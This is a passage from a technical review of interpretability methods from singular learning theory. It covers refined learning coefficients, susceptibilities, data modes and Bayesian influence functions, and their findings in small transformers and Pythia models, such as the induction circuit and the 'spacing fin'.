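Changing the dataset doesn't always reveal much. Wang and colleagues also computed coefficients for the whole network on children's stories, Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts, several human languages and several programming languages. Except for the programming languages, each dataset gave roughly the original training curve shifted up or down. Among the abstracts, mathematics had the highest values, followed by computer science, physics and economics. Some stage boundaries moved slightly, but they attribute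 this to a change in nβ from 23 to 30 rather than the data. The code result stands out partly because there was a clear hypothesis about which components should respond and in which direction.

### A smaller model as the source of data

A dataset's targets can also come from another model instead of human text. Wang and colleagues kept ordinary text as input but replaced the usual loss with the divergence between a one-layer transformer's predicted probabilities and those of the two-layer network. A single layer can learn simple multigrams but can't combine heads across layers, so this loss should mostly reflect what the two-layer network's heads contribute to simple multigrams.

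Early in training, each head's coefficient on this target was similar to its coefficient on real text. Around stage LM3, when the two-layer network begins to behave differently from a one-layer one, the coefficients on the one-layer target fell relative to those on real text. This was easy to explain for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which contributed to predicting simple multigrams early on and later took on other functions. But the coefficients of the multigram heads in the first layer fell just as markedly, even though ablations indicated that these heads were involved in predicting multigrams throughout training.

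Wang and colleagues proposed that these first-layer heads had lost some simple multigrams and begun to support multigram heads in the second layer. The fall in the coefficients is weak evidence for this, because they could fall without any head losing what it had learned. Once the two-layer network predicts text better than the one-layer model, its weights are no longer at a minimum of the divergence from that model, and the resulting slope lowers the estimate. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a constant slope of steepness g lowers it by 4.5g².

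The stronger evidence comes from other methods. At step 8,500, ablating the first-layer head 0:7 mainly made the model worse at completing words and names such as "transformation" and "Fitzgerald". By the end of training, it mainly made the model worse at closing brackets and quotation marks. Ablating head 1:5 in the second layer hurts the same predictions. The prediction of "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" also moved between layers, from head 0:0 to head 1:0.

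Wang and colleagues tested the connection between the layers directly. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, recorded what 1:5 then produced, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run of the network. This isolates the effect that the first-layer heads have through 1:5. The intervention raised the loss on sentences with nested brackets, starting at about the point in training the hypothesis predicted. With brackets that were not nested, the effect was small by the end of training. A separate score computed from the weights showed that the second-layer multigram heads read more from the first-layer ones during stage LM4.

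Wang and colleagues call this arrangement the multigram circuit and believe it is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural text. The refined coefficient drew attention to the right heads at the right time, but most of the evidence came from the ablations and the weight-based score.

### Simpler measurements of the same heads

Researchers can also study components with tools that need less computation or are more familiar, so it matters whether the refined LLC reveals anything that those tools do not. Wang and colleagues compared it with ablation and with several measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The most successful of these was the Hessian trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

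At the end of training, ranking the heads by LLC gave an order very close to the one from an ablation that swaps a head's output for its output on a different input. Ranking them by Hessian trace gave a similar order. An ablation would therefore have been enough to rank the heads of the finished network on its training text, and it generally takes less computation.

The Hessian trace for the whole network also differed from the LLC over the course of training. It did not show the boundary between LM2 and LM3, and it kept rising after LM4, when the LLC had mostly levelled off. The closed form suggests a reason for the second difference. Once a direction is almost fully constrained by the LLC's measure, more curvature still raises the trace but barely changes the LLC estimate. For example, if a direction's curvature grows from 67 to 670, its contribution to the trace grows tenfold, but at these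 settings its contribution to the LLC estimate rises only from 0.455 to 0.495.

For single heads, the Hessian trace did not clearly separate 1:6 from the multigram heads, and ablation separated it less clearly than the LLC did. On code, the trace was so noisy that Wang and colleagues consider the result inconclusive and suspect their procedure may be at fault. Ablation was much better at distinguishing head 0:0, which spread its attention over blank spaces for part of training. Wang and colleagues also tried to count the directions with large curvature, but the count depended too much on the threshold they chose.

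The advantage of the refined LLC in this network therefore rests mainly on the shapes of its curves and the code measurements. The refined LLC also takes more tuning than the Hessian trace. Wang and colleagues claim only that the order of the heads is probably right, not that their values are accurate. The previous section showed that weakly constrained directions can reverse even the order.

### A circuit identified without geometry

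Wang and colleagues used the coefficients and the ablations together to work out what the heads in the small transformer do. Ji and colleagues set up a cleaner test in Pythia-1B. They identified a circuit through interventions alone, then checked whether the geometry matched it. The test uses four types of brackets, nested up to sixteen deep. Each of the model's 16 layers has eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each position separately), for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues measured every component at 154 checkpoints.

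To find the circuit, they ablated each component, then restored components to a damaged model until most of its performance returned. Further tests assigned roles to 26 components in five stages:

1. Components in the first layer encode the current bracket.
2. Components in the next five layers update a record of which brackets are still open.
3. Heads in later layers read the type of bracket that must close next.
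4. An MLP in the middle of the network converts that type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

Removing the directions that carry the record of open brackets lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4 percent to 14.8 percent, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 percent. This is strong evidence for the circuit, although the model has only partly learned the task.

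At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues compared each component's LLC estimate with the change in predictions when they set its output to zero. The rank correlation was 0.64, so components that the data constrain more also tended to affect predictions more when removed. But the LLC estimates ranked the components almost identically to the Fisher trace, which is the sum of curvatures for the self-labeled loss (rank correlation 0.997). The closed form predicts this agreement when nβ/γ is small, as it was here.

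The agreement also depended on the inputs. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation with ablation fell to 0.16. That text had only 177 scored positions, against 5,493 in the synthetic strings. The choice of units, which the theory leaves open, mattered too. When every weight could move by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. This change also altered the overall size of the perturbations, so it doesn't show which units are better.

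Ji and colleagues compared changes from one training checkpoint to the next, using partial rank correlations to control for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in a component's ablation effect was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 percent of components.

Much of this agreement came from a trend across the whole model. A component's Fisher trace had almost the same correlation with the median ablation effect of all the components as with the component's own ablation effect. The table compares the Fisher trace with two other measures. All its correlations use changes between neighboring checkpoints, and those for the other two measures also control for the Fisher trace.

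| Measure of a component | Own ablation effect | Median effect of all components | Effect of a random other component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| LLC estimate at nβ/γ = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Sensitivity to rescaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

At this large nβ/γ, the LLC estimate is close to a count of constrained directions, and it contains information about the individual component that the Fisher trace doesn't. But it works poorly for the components of most interest, those inside the circuit. The correlation was only 0.09 for these 26 components, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence mainly along directions that the data already constrain, so its effect grows without increasing the count.

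The last measure in the table is the curvature of the loss as a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Its correlation of 0.97 with the effect of setting the output to zero is partly expected, since setting the output to zero is a larger version of the same change.

Growth beyond the quadratic hardly affected the estimates for single components, so in this model the coefficient summarizes curvature. The choice of summary matters, because adding up a component's curvatures gives a different picture of it than counting the large ones. Perturbing two components together gave a weak sign of something beyond curvature. A measure of their interaction beyond ordinary curvature had median correlations of 0.14 to 0.16 with the interaction between their ablations, compared with about 0.05 for matched pairs outside the hypothesized circuit connections.

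Measuring components separately can be misleading when they do overlapping work, as the eight heads of the first layer do. Removing all eight together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the joint effect. At the final checkpoint, the overlap instead made the group's joint LLC estimate slightly smaller than the sum of the heads' separate estimates (3.90 versus 4.14).

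A component's coefficient also depends on the rest of the network. To find out why Fisher traces change, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. On average, weights elsewhere in the network accounted for about four fifths of the change in a component's trace, and its own weights for the rest. Late in training, the traces rose because the components' inputs changed. Changes in the components' own weights alone would have lowered the traces slightly.

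These results come from one model and one synthetic task, so the numbers may not carry over to other models. But Pythia-1B is far larger than the transformer in which the refined coefficients looked most useful, and the extra information in the coefficient was harder to find in Pythia-1B.

### What a high value means

A high refined coefficient means that the dataset constrains the component. Many independent changes to the component's weights would raise the loss on that dataset or, with a self-labeled loss, change the network's predictions on it.

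The coefficient does not measure how much a part of the network affects the output. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is s·θ, with θ = 1 after training. The weight θ has a coefficient of 1/2 for every nonzero s, but setting it to zero changes the output by s, which can be any size. At a practical tolerance, the estimated coefficient depends on s, but it levels off at 1/2 as s grows, while the effect of removing the weight keeps increasing.

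A high coefficient also doesn't show that the dataset created the component, because the coefficient describes only how the finished weights relate to the chosen data. Suppose the two-weight network is trained only on the input (1, 1) and happens to end with both weights at 0. Measured on (1, 0), the weight u has a coefficient of 1/2 and v has a coefficient of 0, even though training never used that input.

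The same caution applies to head 1:6. Wang and colleagues write that it "may have been significantly influenced by code". Its high coefficient on code is compatible with that, but also with the head having learned to complete repeated patterns from the names, headings and lists in ordinary prose, and then being useful for repeated variable names. The order in which the two induction heads developed doesn't show which explanation is right, because both developed while the network was training on the same mixture. To find out, researchers would have to change the training data, for example by retraining the network with less code, and see whether a head like 1:6 still develops.

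## Susceptibilities: how a trained network responds to a small change in its data

Retraining a network to answer every question about its data takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to learn something about the effects of changing the data from the trained network alone. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the susceptibility, which measures how the localized posterior around a trained network shifts when the data distribution shifts slightly. It can show how head 1:6 would respond to slightly more code now, but not whether code in the training text produced that head. The name comes from physics, where the magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which a material's magnetization changes as an external field grows from zero.

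### From a mixture of datasets to a covariance

Let q be the training distribution and q′ a probe distribution, such as computer code. Baker and colleagues mix the two:

q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′

At h = 0 this is the training distribution, and at h = 0.01 one example in a hundred comes from the probe. Write L′ for the loss on the probe distribution. A loss is an average over examples, so the loss on the mixture is

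L_h(w) = L(w) + h·ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

A different loss gives a different localized posterior, and so a different posterior average for an observable φ(w), which can be any function of the weights. Write ⟨φ⟩_h for that average. The susceptibility is its rate of change at h = 0, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h / dh at h = 0

Replacing L with L_h multiplies the posterior weight of each setting w by exp(−nβ·h·ΔL(w)), which is about 1 − nβ·h·ΔL(w) when h is small. Settings that do worse on the probe data, relative to the training data, therefore lose weight. After rescaling so that the total weight is still 1, the new average is

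⟨φ⟩_h ≈ (⟨φ⟩ − nβ·h·⟨φ·ΔL⟩) / (1 − nβ·h·⟨ΔL⟩) ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβ·h·(⟨φ·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩·⟨ΔL⟩)

The last bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Taking the slope in h and dividing by nβ gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Every average on the right-hand side is over the unperturbed posterior, so there is no need to retrain the network or sample from the posterior for the mixture. The same SGLD draws work for any number of probe datasets, because each new probe only requires evaluating its loss at the weights already drawn.

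The draws are still costly because each component needs its own chains. Baker and colleagues report spending about $2,000 on one checkpoint of the language model Pythia-410M and about $5,000 on one of Pythia-1.4B. Both models have 384 attention heads.

The formula is a first-order approximation that holds while nβ·h times the typical variation in ΔL is well below 1. If nβ = 30 and ΔL varies by about 0.1 between draws, that product is 0.03 for h = 0.01 but 3 for h = 1, where the probe fully replaces the training data. The susceptibility is therefore a poor guide to what would happen under full replacement.

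The trained weights may also be far from a minimum of the probe loss, so Baker and colleagues use a probe that mixes nine parts training text with one part new data. Because ΔL is linear in the data distribution, this dilution just scales the susceptibility by 0.1. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences in the size of susceptibilities between probes, because the scale of h is arbitrary and some datasets are much farther from the training text than others.

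### The observable for one component

To study a component, Baker and colleagues choose as their observable the excess training loss when only that component's weights vary:

φ_C(w) = L(w) − L(w*), with all weights outside the component held at their trained values

The posterior average of this observable, multiplied by nβ, is the estimate of the weight-refined LLC. Baker and colleagues therefore describe the susceptibility as "a kind of" rate of change of the LLC. The exact relation is looser, as they explain in an appendix. The refined LLC estimate on the mixture is

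λ̂_h = nβ · ⟨L_h(w) − L_h(w*)⟩_h

Here h appears twice, once in the posterior and once in the loss being averaged. The susceptibility keeps the observable fixed and tracks only the change in the posterior. Differentiating λ̂_h at h = 0 gives both parts:

dλ̂/dh = (nβ)²·χ + nβ·⟨ΔL(w) − ΔL(w*)⟩

The extra term can be large enough that the LLC estimate rises even though the susceptibility is negative. Suppose a component has a single weight, its loss has curvature 1 on the training data and 2 on the probe data, and nβ = 100 and γ = 1. The term with χ is then about −0.490 and the extra term is about +0.495, so the LLC estimate rises at a rate of only 0.005.

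In this example, the probe data confine the weight to a narrower range, so the training loss varies less and its posterior average falls. The LLC estimate hardly changes because it also includes the steeper loss on the new data. A negative susceptibility therefore means that settings of the component that do badly on the training data tend to do even worse on the probe data, not that the component's LLC is falling.

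### One token at a time

A dataset such as computer code contains many patterns, and a single number for all of it doesn't show which ones a component responds to. We can split the susceptibility into contributions from individual tokens. Let ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y | x, w) be the loss on token y in context x. The per-token susceptibility is

χ_xy = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

This is the response to giving slightly more weight to y after x. Averaging ℓ_xy over the probe distribution gives L′. Because covariance is linear, averaging χ_xy over the same distribution gives −Cov(φ_C, L′ − L), the susceptibility to that probe. We can therefore average the same per-token values over any probe distribution to get the susceptibility to it. Averaging them over the training distribution gives zero, because L′ − L is then zero.

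Suppose a sampler returns four draws of a component's weights:

| Draw | Excess training loss | Token loss minus training loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.0325 |

The covariance is 0.0325 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0075, so the susceptibility is −0.0075. Changes to this component that worsen the network's predictions overall tend to worsen its prediction of this token more.

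Baker and colleagues checked the averaging rule in the small two-layer transformer by comparing averaged per-token values with susceptibilities estimated directly. The correlation was 0.958. Because they had diluted the probes to one tenth, the averages should have been 10 times the direct values, and the fitted slope was 9.79. The two estimates agree, but the same kind of SGLD sampling produced both, so their agreement doesn't show that the sampler draws from the right distribution. They used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, with chains of only 100 draws for the per-token values, and they name sampling quality as the method's main limitation.

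The estimator in their code also differs slightly from an ordinary covariance. It computes ⟨φ_C·ΔL⟩ and ⟨φ_C⟩ from draws in which only the component varies, but ⟨ΔL⟩ from draws in which the whole network varies. The result is minus the covariance within the component's own draws, plus an extra term: the component's average excess loss times the gap between the two averages of ΔL. The whole-network part of this term has the same pattern across tokens for every component and differs only in scale, so it could make components look more alike than they are.

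### Expression and suppression

The sign of a per-token susceptibility is easier to interpret after expanding the covariance. Since φ_C is the training loss minus a constant,

χ_xy = Var(φ_C) − Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy)

Only the covariance depends on the token. Before analyzing the values for a component, Baker and colleagues standardize them by subtracting their mean over the sampled tokens and dividing by their standard deviation. They argue that this removes the variance term, so that the sign depends on how the token's own loss moves with the training loss.

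A negative standardized value is interpreted as expression. Changes to the component that raise the training loss also make y less likely after x, as we would expect if the component helps to predict y there. A positive value is interpreted as suppression, where changes that raise the training loss make y more likely. The component might then be lowering the probability of y directly or promoting another continuation.

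The reading of positive values is too strong, because subtracting the mean also subtracts the effect on an average token. Consider three more tokens measured on the same four draws, where the variance of the excess loss is 0.0125:

| Change in the token's loss as the training loss rises | Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy) | χ_xy |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 1.6 times as fast (the token above) | 0.02 | −0.0075 |
| Rises half as fast | 0.00625 | +0.00625 |
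| Stays the same | 0 | +0.0125 |
| Falls half as fast | −0.00625 | +0.01875 |

For tokens drawn from the training distribution, the mean susceptibility is already zero, so standardizing doesn't change these signs. Three of the four tokens have positive susceptibilities, but the component works against only the last one. It has no effect on the third and helps with the second, but less than it helps with an average token. A positive value therefore means only that the token depends on the component less than average. A stricter test for suppression would be whether χ_xy is greater than the variance of the excess loss, which we can estimate from the same draws.

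Other interpretability researchers have identified neurons that directly lower the scores of particular tokens. In a preliminary comparison, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between these neurons and their own notion of suppression.

### The response matrix

The susceptibilities of many components to many tokens form a response matrix X. Each row corresponds to a token in its context, each column corresponds to a component, and each entry measures how that component responds to slightly more weight on that token. Rows can also correspond to whole probe datasets.

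Baker and colleagues look for structure in X with principal component analysis. They standardize the columns, then write the matrix as a sum of terms, each the product of a list of scores for the tokens and a list of loadings for the network's components. The first term accounts for as much of the variance as one such product can, the second for as much of the remainder as possible, and so on. They call this use of the matrix structural inference.

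For example, suppose tokens that complete a repeated pattern have susceptibility −1 in one group of heads and +1 in all the others, while tokens that end a word have the reverse. Every row is then plus or minus the same list of numbers, so a single principal component reproduces the whole matrix. Its loadings separate the two groups of heads, and its scores separate the two kinds of token. Reversing the signs of both the loadings and the scores leaves their product unchanged, so the sign of a loading can only be interpreted alongside the scores.

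In the small transformer, one principal component picked out the induction circuit in roughly this way, but a pattern shared by all the heads accounted for most of the variance. The unusual average in the estimator could have contributed to that pattern.

### Patterns in the data as modes

Patterns in the data may help explain why responses to thousands of tokens reduce to a few patterns. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, define patterns in the data without referring to any network. They arrange the probabilities q(y | x) in a table with a column for each context x and a row for each continuation y, and multiply each column by the square root of that context's frequency. A singular value decomposition then splits the table into modes. Each mode pairs a weighted group of contexts with a weighted group of continuations, and its singular value measures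 its strength.

In the simplest case, one token always follows a given context and never follows any other. The pair forms its own mode, whose singular value is the square root of the context's frequency. If the context makes up 1 percent of the data, the singular value is 0.1.

Modes in real text are less tidy. Chen and Murfet found one in the Pile that connects contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to", and another that connects unfinished parentheses to closing brackets. They computed these examples without the frequency weighting, so the examples illustrate the idea but don't exactly match the definition of a mode.

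Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, use modes to explain why different tokens can produce similar responses. The loss on any token can be written as a sum over pairs of context patterns and continuation patterns. Let m label such a pair. Because covariance is linear, the susceptibility splits in the same way:

χ_xy = Σ_m s_m(x, y)·χ_m − χ̄

The number s_m(x, y) measures how much pattern m accounts for y following x and depends only on the data. The number χ_m is the component's response to that pattern and depends on the network. The constant χ̄ makes the average over the training distribution zero.

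Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar values of s_m, so every component should respond to them similarly. The converse fails because if two tokens differ only in a pattern in the data that none of the measured components responds to, their rows in the response matrix look the same.

For whole probe datasets, Baker and colleagues write the same relation as a matrix product, X = C·P, where C records how much each probe changes each mode and P records how strongly each component responds to each mode. They derive this for probes that change which tokens follow a context but not how common the contexts are, whereas real datasets such as legal text change both. Averaging the per-token formula over a dataset gives the same kind of product without that restriction. Every context in the dataset must still have nonzero probability under the training distribution, because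 the modes of the training data are not defined for contexts that never occur in it.

The product helps explain why X has structure, but X alone does not determine C and P. Multiplying C by any invertible matrix and P by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. Principal component analysis chooses one factorization by requiring the patterns to be uncorrelated, but the true responses to modes may be correlated. A matrix with sixteen columns also has at most sixteen principal components, and language contains far more patterns than that. Baker and colleagues therefore claim only to recover combinations of modes or a coarse version of them.

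Weak modes may have little effect on the sampler. Chen and Murfet compare two SGLD chains with identical noise, one run on the true data distribution and the other on a version without its weakest modes. If those modes hardly affect the model's gradients, the chains stay close together, so an LLC estimate from the true distribution effectively describes the simplified one.

Their proof requires nβ times the largest curvature to be less than γ. With Baker and colleagues' settings, the largest curvature must be below 10, but Wang and colleagues found values of up to about 5,000 while the same small transformer was training. The theorem therefore does not cover the sampling in that network, though it makes it plausible that the sampler misses weak patterns.

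### Connecting training examples to behavior elsewhere

An observable does not have to involve the training loss or a single component. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the loss on a query, meaning any example whose prediction one wants to explain. The Bayesian influence of training example i on query j is

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓ_i, ℓ_j)

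where ℓ_i and ℓ_j are the two losses and the covariance is over the localized posterior. A negative value means that giving example i more weight would lower the average loss on the query. The query plays no part in drawing the samples, so it can come from held-out data, and one set of draws gives the influence of many training examples on many queries.

Statisticians have long used influence functions for the same purpose. The classical version asks how the minimum of the training loss would move if example i had slightly more weight, and how that movement would change the query loss. To answer, it multiplies the gradients of the two losses by the inverse of the Hessian H of the total training loss:

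IF(i, j) = −g_jᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_i

The inverse doesn't exist if some direction has zero curvature, as in degenerate networks. A common remedy is to add a constant γ to every curvature before inverting. Kreer and colleagues show that this damped version is the leading term of the Bayesian influence function when the localized posterior is close to a Gaussian. This γ is also the strength of the spring that holds the samples near the trained weights. The covariance also includes effects of curvature and higher-order terms that the classical formula leaves out.

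The component observable of Baker and colleagues uses the excess training loss, which has no slope at a minimum. If the excess loss is also purely quadratic, moving a weight up or down by the same amount raises it equally. Any slope in the token's loss then cancels out of the covariance, and only the curvature of the token's loss affects the susceptibility. An influence function, by contrast, mainly compares slopes.

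A training example and a query can be almost unrelated even when the network does well on both. For the earlier two-weight network with both weights at 0, training only on the input (1, 1) and querying on (1, 0) gives the losses (u + v)² and u². With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the influence has the desired negative sign, but the correlation between the two losses is only about 0.0025. Nearly all the variation in the query loss comes from the direction that the training input does not constrain.

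Kreer and colleagues tested whether these posterior averages predict the result of retraining a network. They trained small image classifiers on many random subsets of a dataset and compared the resulting query losses with the predicted ones. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical influence function, and both did better than two simpler methods. Their method was slightly better on small datasets, and EK-FAC was slightly better on larger ones, within the margin of error.

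This is some of the most direct evidence that covariances over a localized posterior are informative about ordinary training, although it concerns the loss on individual images, not the responses of attention heads. But the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC in a fine-tuning experiment with Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the greater difficulty of sampling in language models.

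## What susceptibilities have shown in language models

Researchers first tried susceptibilities on the small two-layer transformer, where earlier work on refined coefficients had established what most of the heads do. This let them check whether they could sort the heads correctly from the response matrix alone, without attention patterns or ablations. Later studies moved to larger models, where the correct grouping isn't known in advance.

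### The induction circuit in a small remainder

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including computer code, legal opinions, patents and emails. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately, using a response matrix that covered the layer's eight heads.

| Component | Variance in first layer | Variance in second layer | Main contrast between tokens | Heads with positive loadings |
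|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, closing brackets and induction patterns against word starts and spaces | All |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against induction patterns | 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6, 1:7 |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against a mixture of other tokens | Five heads, including 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5 |

The first component dominates because the heads respond to most tokens in almost the same way. With eight standardized columns and roughly equal loadings, a share of 99.14 percent implies an average correlation of about 0.99 between pairs of heads in the second layer. In the first layer, the average is about 0.95. Baker and colleagues connect this component to word segmentation because it separates tokens that begin words from tokens that end them.

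The induction circuit appears only in the second component, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variance in the second layer. A component this small could easily be noise, so it needs other evidence to support it. It could still be meaningful, because its share of the variance measures how much the heads differ, and these heads differ very little.

The best evidence is that the positive loadings fall on exactly the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads. Because the first component has nearly equal loadings, the second must have loadings of both signs, and each layer's eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways. Random splits would therefore match the known heads in both layers about once in 16,000 tries. This slightly overstates the evidence, because Baker and colleagues count the current-token head as part of the induction circuit,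 and the textbook circuit doesn't include one.

They also found the same match in three more networks, which they trained from different starting points. The relevant heads sit in different places in each:

| Network | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

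All the susceptibility values for a head come from the same few hundred draws of its weights, so sampling more tokens can't average out the sampler's errors. Repeating the measurement on four separately trained networks, each with its own sampling chains, is a much better safeguard against those errors.

Baker and colleagues also checked whether susceptibilities just repeat something easier to measure. Across tokens, susceptibilities had very small correlations with the network's loss and with the increase in loss after ablating a head. The same token could have a positive susceptibility in one context and a negative one in another, and for some heads in the second layer the values tended to rise with context length. These checks show that susceptibilities aren't equivalent to the loss or an ablation score, but not that they are accurate, since pure noise would also have a low correlation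 with both.

The match for the third component is weaker than the one for induction, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Ablations had linked heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5 to the prediction of closing brackets, which fits the tokens at the component's negative end. But head 1:4 also has a positive loading, and its role is unclear, though they suggest that it handles patterns resembling brackets, such as the punctuation in web addresses.

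They interpret the second component as showing that the induction circuit expresses induction patterns while the other heads suppress them. That is true only relative to the first component, which raises the values for induction patterns in every head. Suppose the first component adds 1 to every head's value for some token, and the second subtracts 0.09 from the two induction heads and adds 0.03 to the other six. These numbers are about the right size for the second layer. The induction heads would then have a value of 0.91 and the others 1.03, so all eight would count as suppressing the token, with the induction heads doing so slightly less. As the previous section explained, a positive value may also mean only that a token depends on a head less than the average token does.

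### How the map of tokens changes during training

As a circuit forms during training, it should change the response matrix. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in the same small transformer. They described each of 260,000 tokens by its susceptibilities in all sixteen heads and repeated the measurement at several points in training.

They plotted these sixteen-number descriptions with UMAP, a method that arranges points in two or three dimensions so that points with similar descriptions stay close together. UMAP distorts large distances and tends to spread points evenly when the original data are uneven, so the shape of a UMAP picture is weak evidence unless another measurement supports it.

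At the end of training, the points form a long, thin body that Wang and colleagues call the "rainbow serpent" because different kinds of token form colored stripes along it. A token's position along the body depends mostly on its average susceptibility across the heads, which the first principal component measures. That component explains 98.81 percent of the variance at step 900 and 95.19 percent at the end of training.

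Going by the early figure, the heads already shared one dominant pattern of response at step 900, when the map showed little separation between kinds of token. Word starts and word endings moved toward opposite ends only during the next two stages. Learning to segment words may therefore explain which tokens end up at which end of the body, but it probably doesn't explain why the body is so thin.

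The body in the UMAP plot thickens as the induction circuit forms. At step 9,000 the stripes do not yet run across the body, but by step 17,500, near the end of stage LM4, induction patterns lie along one side and word endings along the other. Over the same period, the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent. This share is calculated directly from the susceptibilities, so the increase can't be an artifact of UMAP.

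The timing agrees with older measurements of the same network. A weight-based score of how strongly the induction heads read from the previous-token heads rises gradually from about step 2,000 and more steeply from about step 8,500. Measures of how the network uses repeated text change mostly during LM4. The average susceptibility to induction patterns also rises slowly from near step 2,000 and faster from shortly before step 10,000.

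Before step 2,000, this average was small and negative in both layers. In the finished network, the standardized values for induction patterns are broadly positive. Someone who measured only the finished network would miss this reversal. A susceptibility describes how the weights respond at one point in training, so data that mattered a great deal while a head was forming may have little effect on it later.

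The induction circuit separates less cleanly when both layers go into one matrix than when each layer is analyzed separately. The second component's loadings are mostly positive in the first layer and negative in the second. Within each layer, the circuit's heads still have the highest loadings, but those of the two induction heads are negative, only less so than the other heads' in their layer. Someone who didn't already know the circuit would probably notice the difference between the layers before the circuit.

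### The spacing fin

Wang and colleagues then looked for changes in the map that no known circuit explained. The largest involved spacing tokens, such as spaces, tabs and line breaks. These were spread along the whole body early in training, began to move toward one end at around step 1,000, and by step 9,000 had partly separated into their own cluster. The cluster later rejoined the body and became what the researchers call the "spacing fin".

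The fin consists mostly of spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented code. The average number of preceding spaces rises farther out along the fin, and some tokens at the edge are in runs of hundreds. The longest run in the sample had 665 spacing tokens before the one the network had to predict. The average susceptibilities of the heads also change steadily as the number of preceding spaces grows, which confirms the trend without UMAP.

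To guard against false clusters, Wang and colleagues redrew the map many times, varying the number of neighbors UMAP considers for each point from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000. They dismissed any feature that did not appear in every version. The fin passed this test and also appears in the other three networks, although the spacing tokens separate from the body in only one of those three.

The fin would have been easy to miss with principal component analysis. It isn't visible in a plot of the first three components, so the information that distinguishes it must lie in later ones, each of which explains at most 0.33 percent of the variance. Similarly, a streak of numbers in the map appears only in the fifth component. In this network, then, components that explain well under one percent of the variance can contain interpretable patterns.

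Wang and colleagues believe that the network develops a structure, possibly spread across many heads, for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them, though they say they lack a complete explanation of the mechanism. The evidence for counting is weaker than the evidence for telling them apart. A long run of spaces usually makes another space easy to predict, so the susceptibilities could change with the length of the run only because the predictions become more certain. The small overall correlation between susceptibility and loss doesn't rule this out, because it covers all tokens and the relation could be much stronger among spaces. To show that the network counts, researchers would need to find where it stores the number and change its predictions by altering that number.

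The fin may also depend heavily on the network's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. This tokenizer has a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens and often treats each space as a separate token. One that groups spaces together would produce far fewer long runs of space tokens. Wang and Murfet later tested the fin's connection to the training data more directly by retraining the network on data reweighted to shrink or enlarge the fin.

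### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues developed an automatic clustering method because looking for unusual shapes in a map becomes impractical when a model responds to hundreds of patterns. They applied it to Pythia-14M, computing susceptibilities for 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a total of 780,000 tokens, each with its context. They also drew a UMAP picture, but only as an illustration.

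The procedure has four main steps:

1. Standardize each head's values, then subtract each token's average across the heads. The second operation removes the shared response that dominated the small transformer and leaves only the differences between heads.
2. Connect each token to its nearest neighbors, giving more weight to closer ones. The weights adapt to how crowded each region is.
3. Starting from one token, find a group of tokens with many connections inside it and few leading out.
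4. Repeat the search to find further groups.

The third step measures how separate a group is by its conductance, the share of the group's connections that lead outside it. If a group's connections have a total weight of 100 and 5 of that goes to tokens outside the group, its conductance is 0.05. Gordon and colleagues search for groups with low conductance using personalized PageRank. In the standard version of that method, a random walk follows the connections from a starting token but keeps jumping back to it. The method adds tokens to the group in order of how often the walk visits them relative to how many connections they have, and stops where the conductance is lowest.

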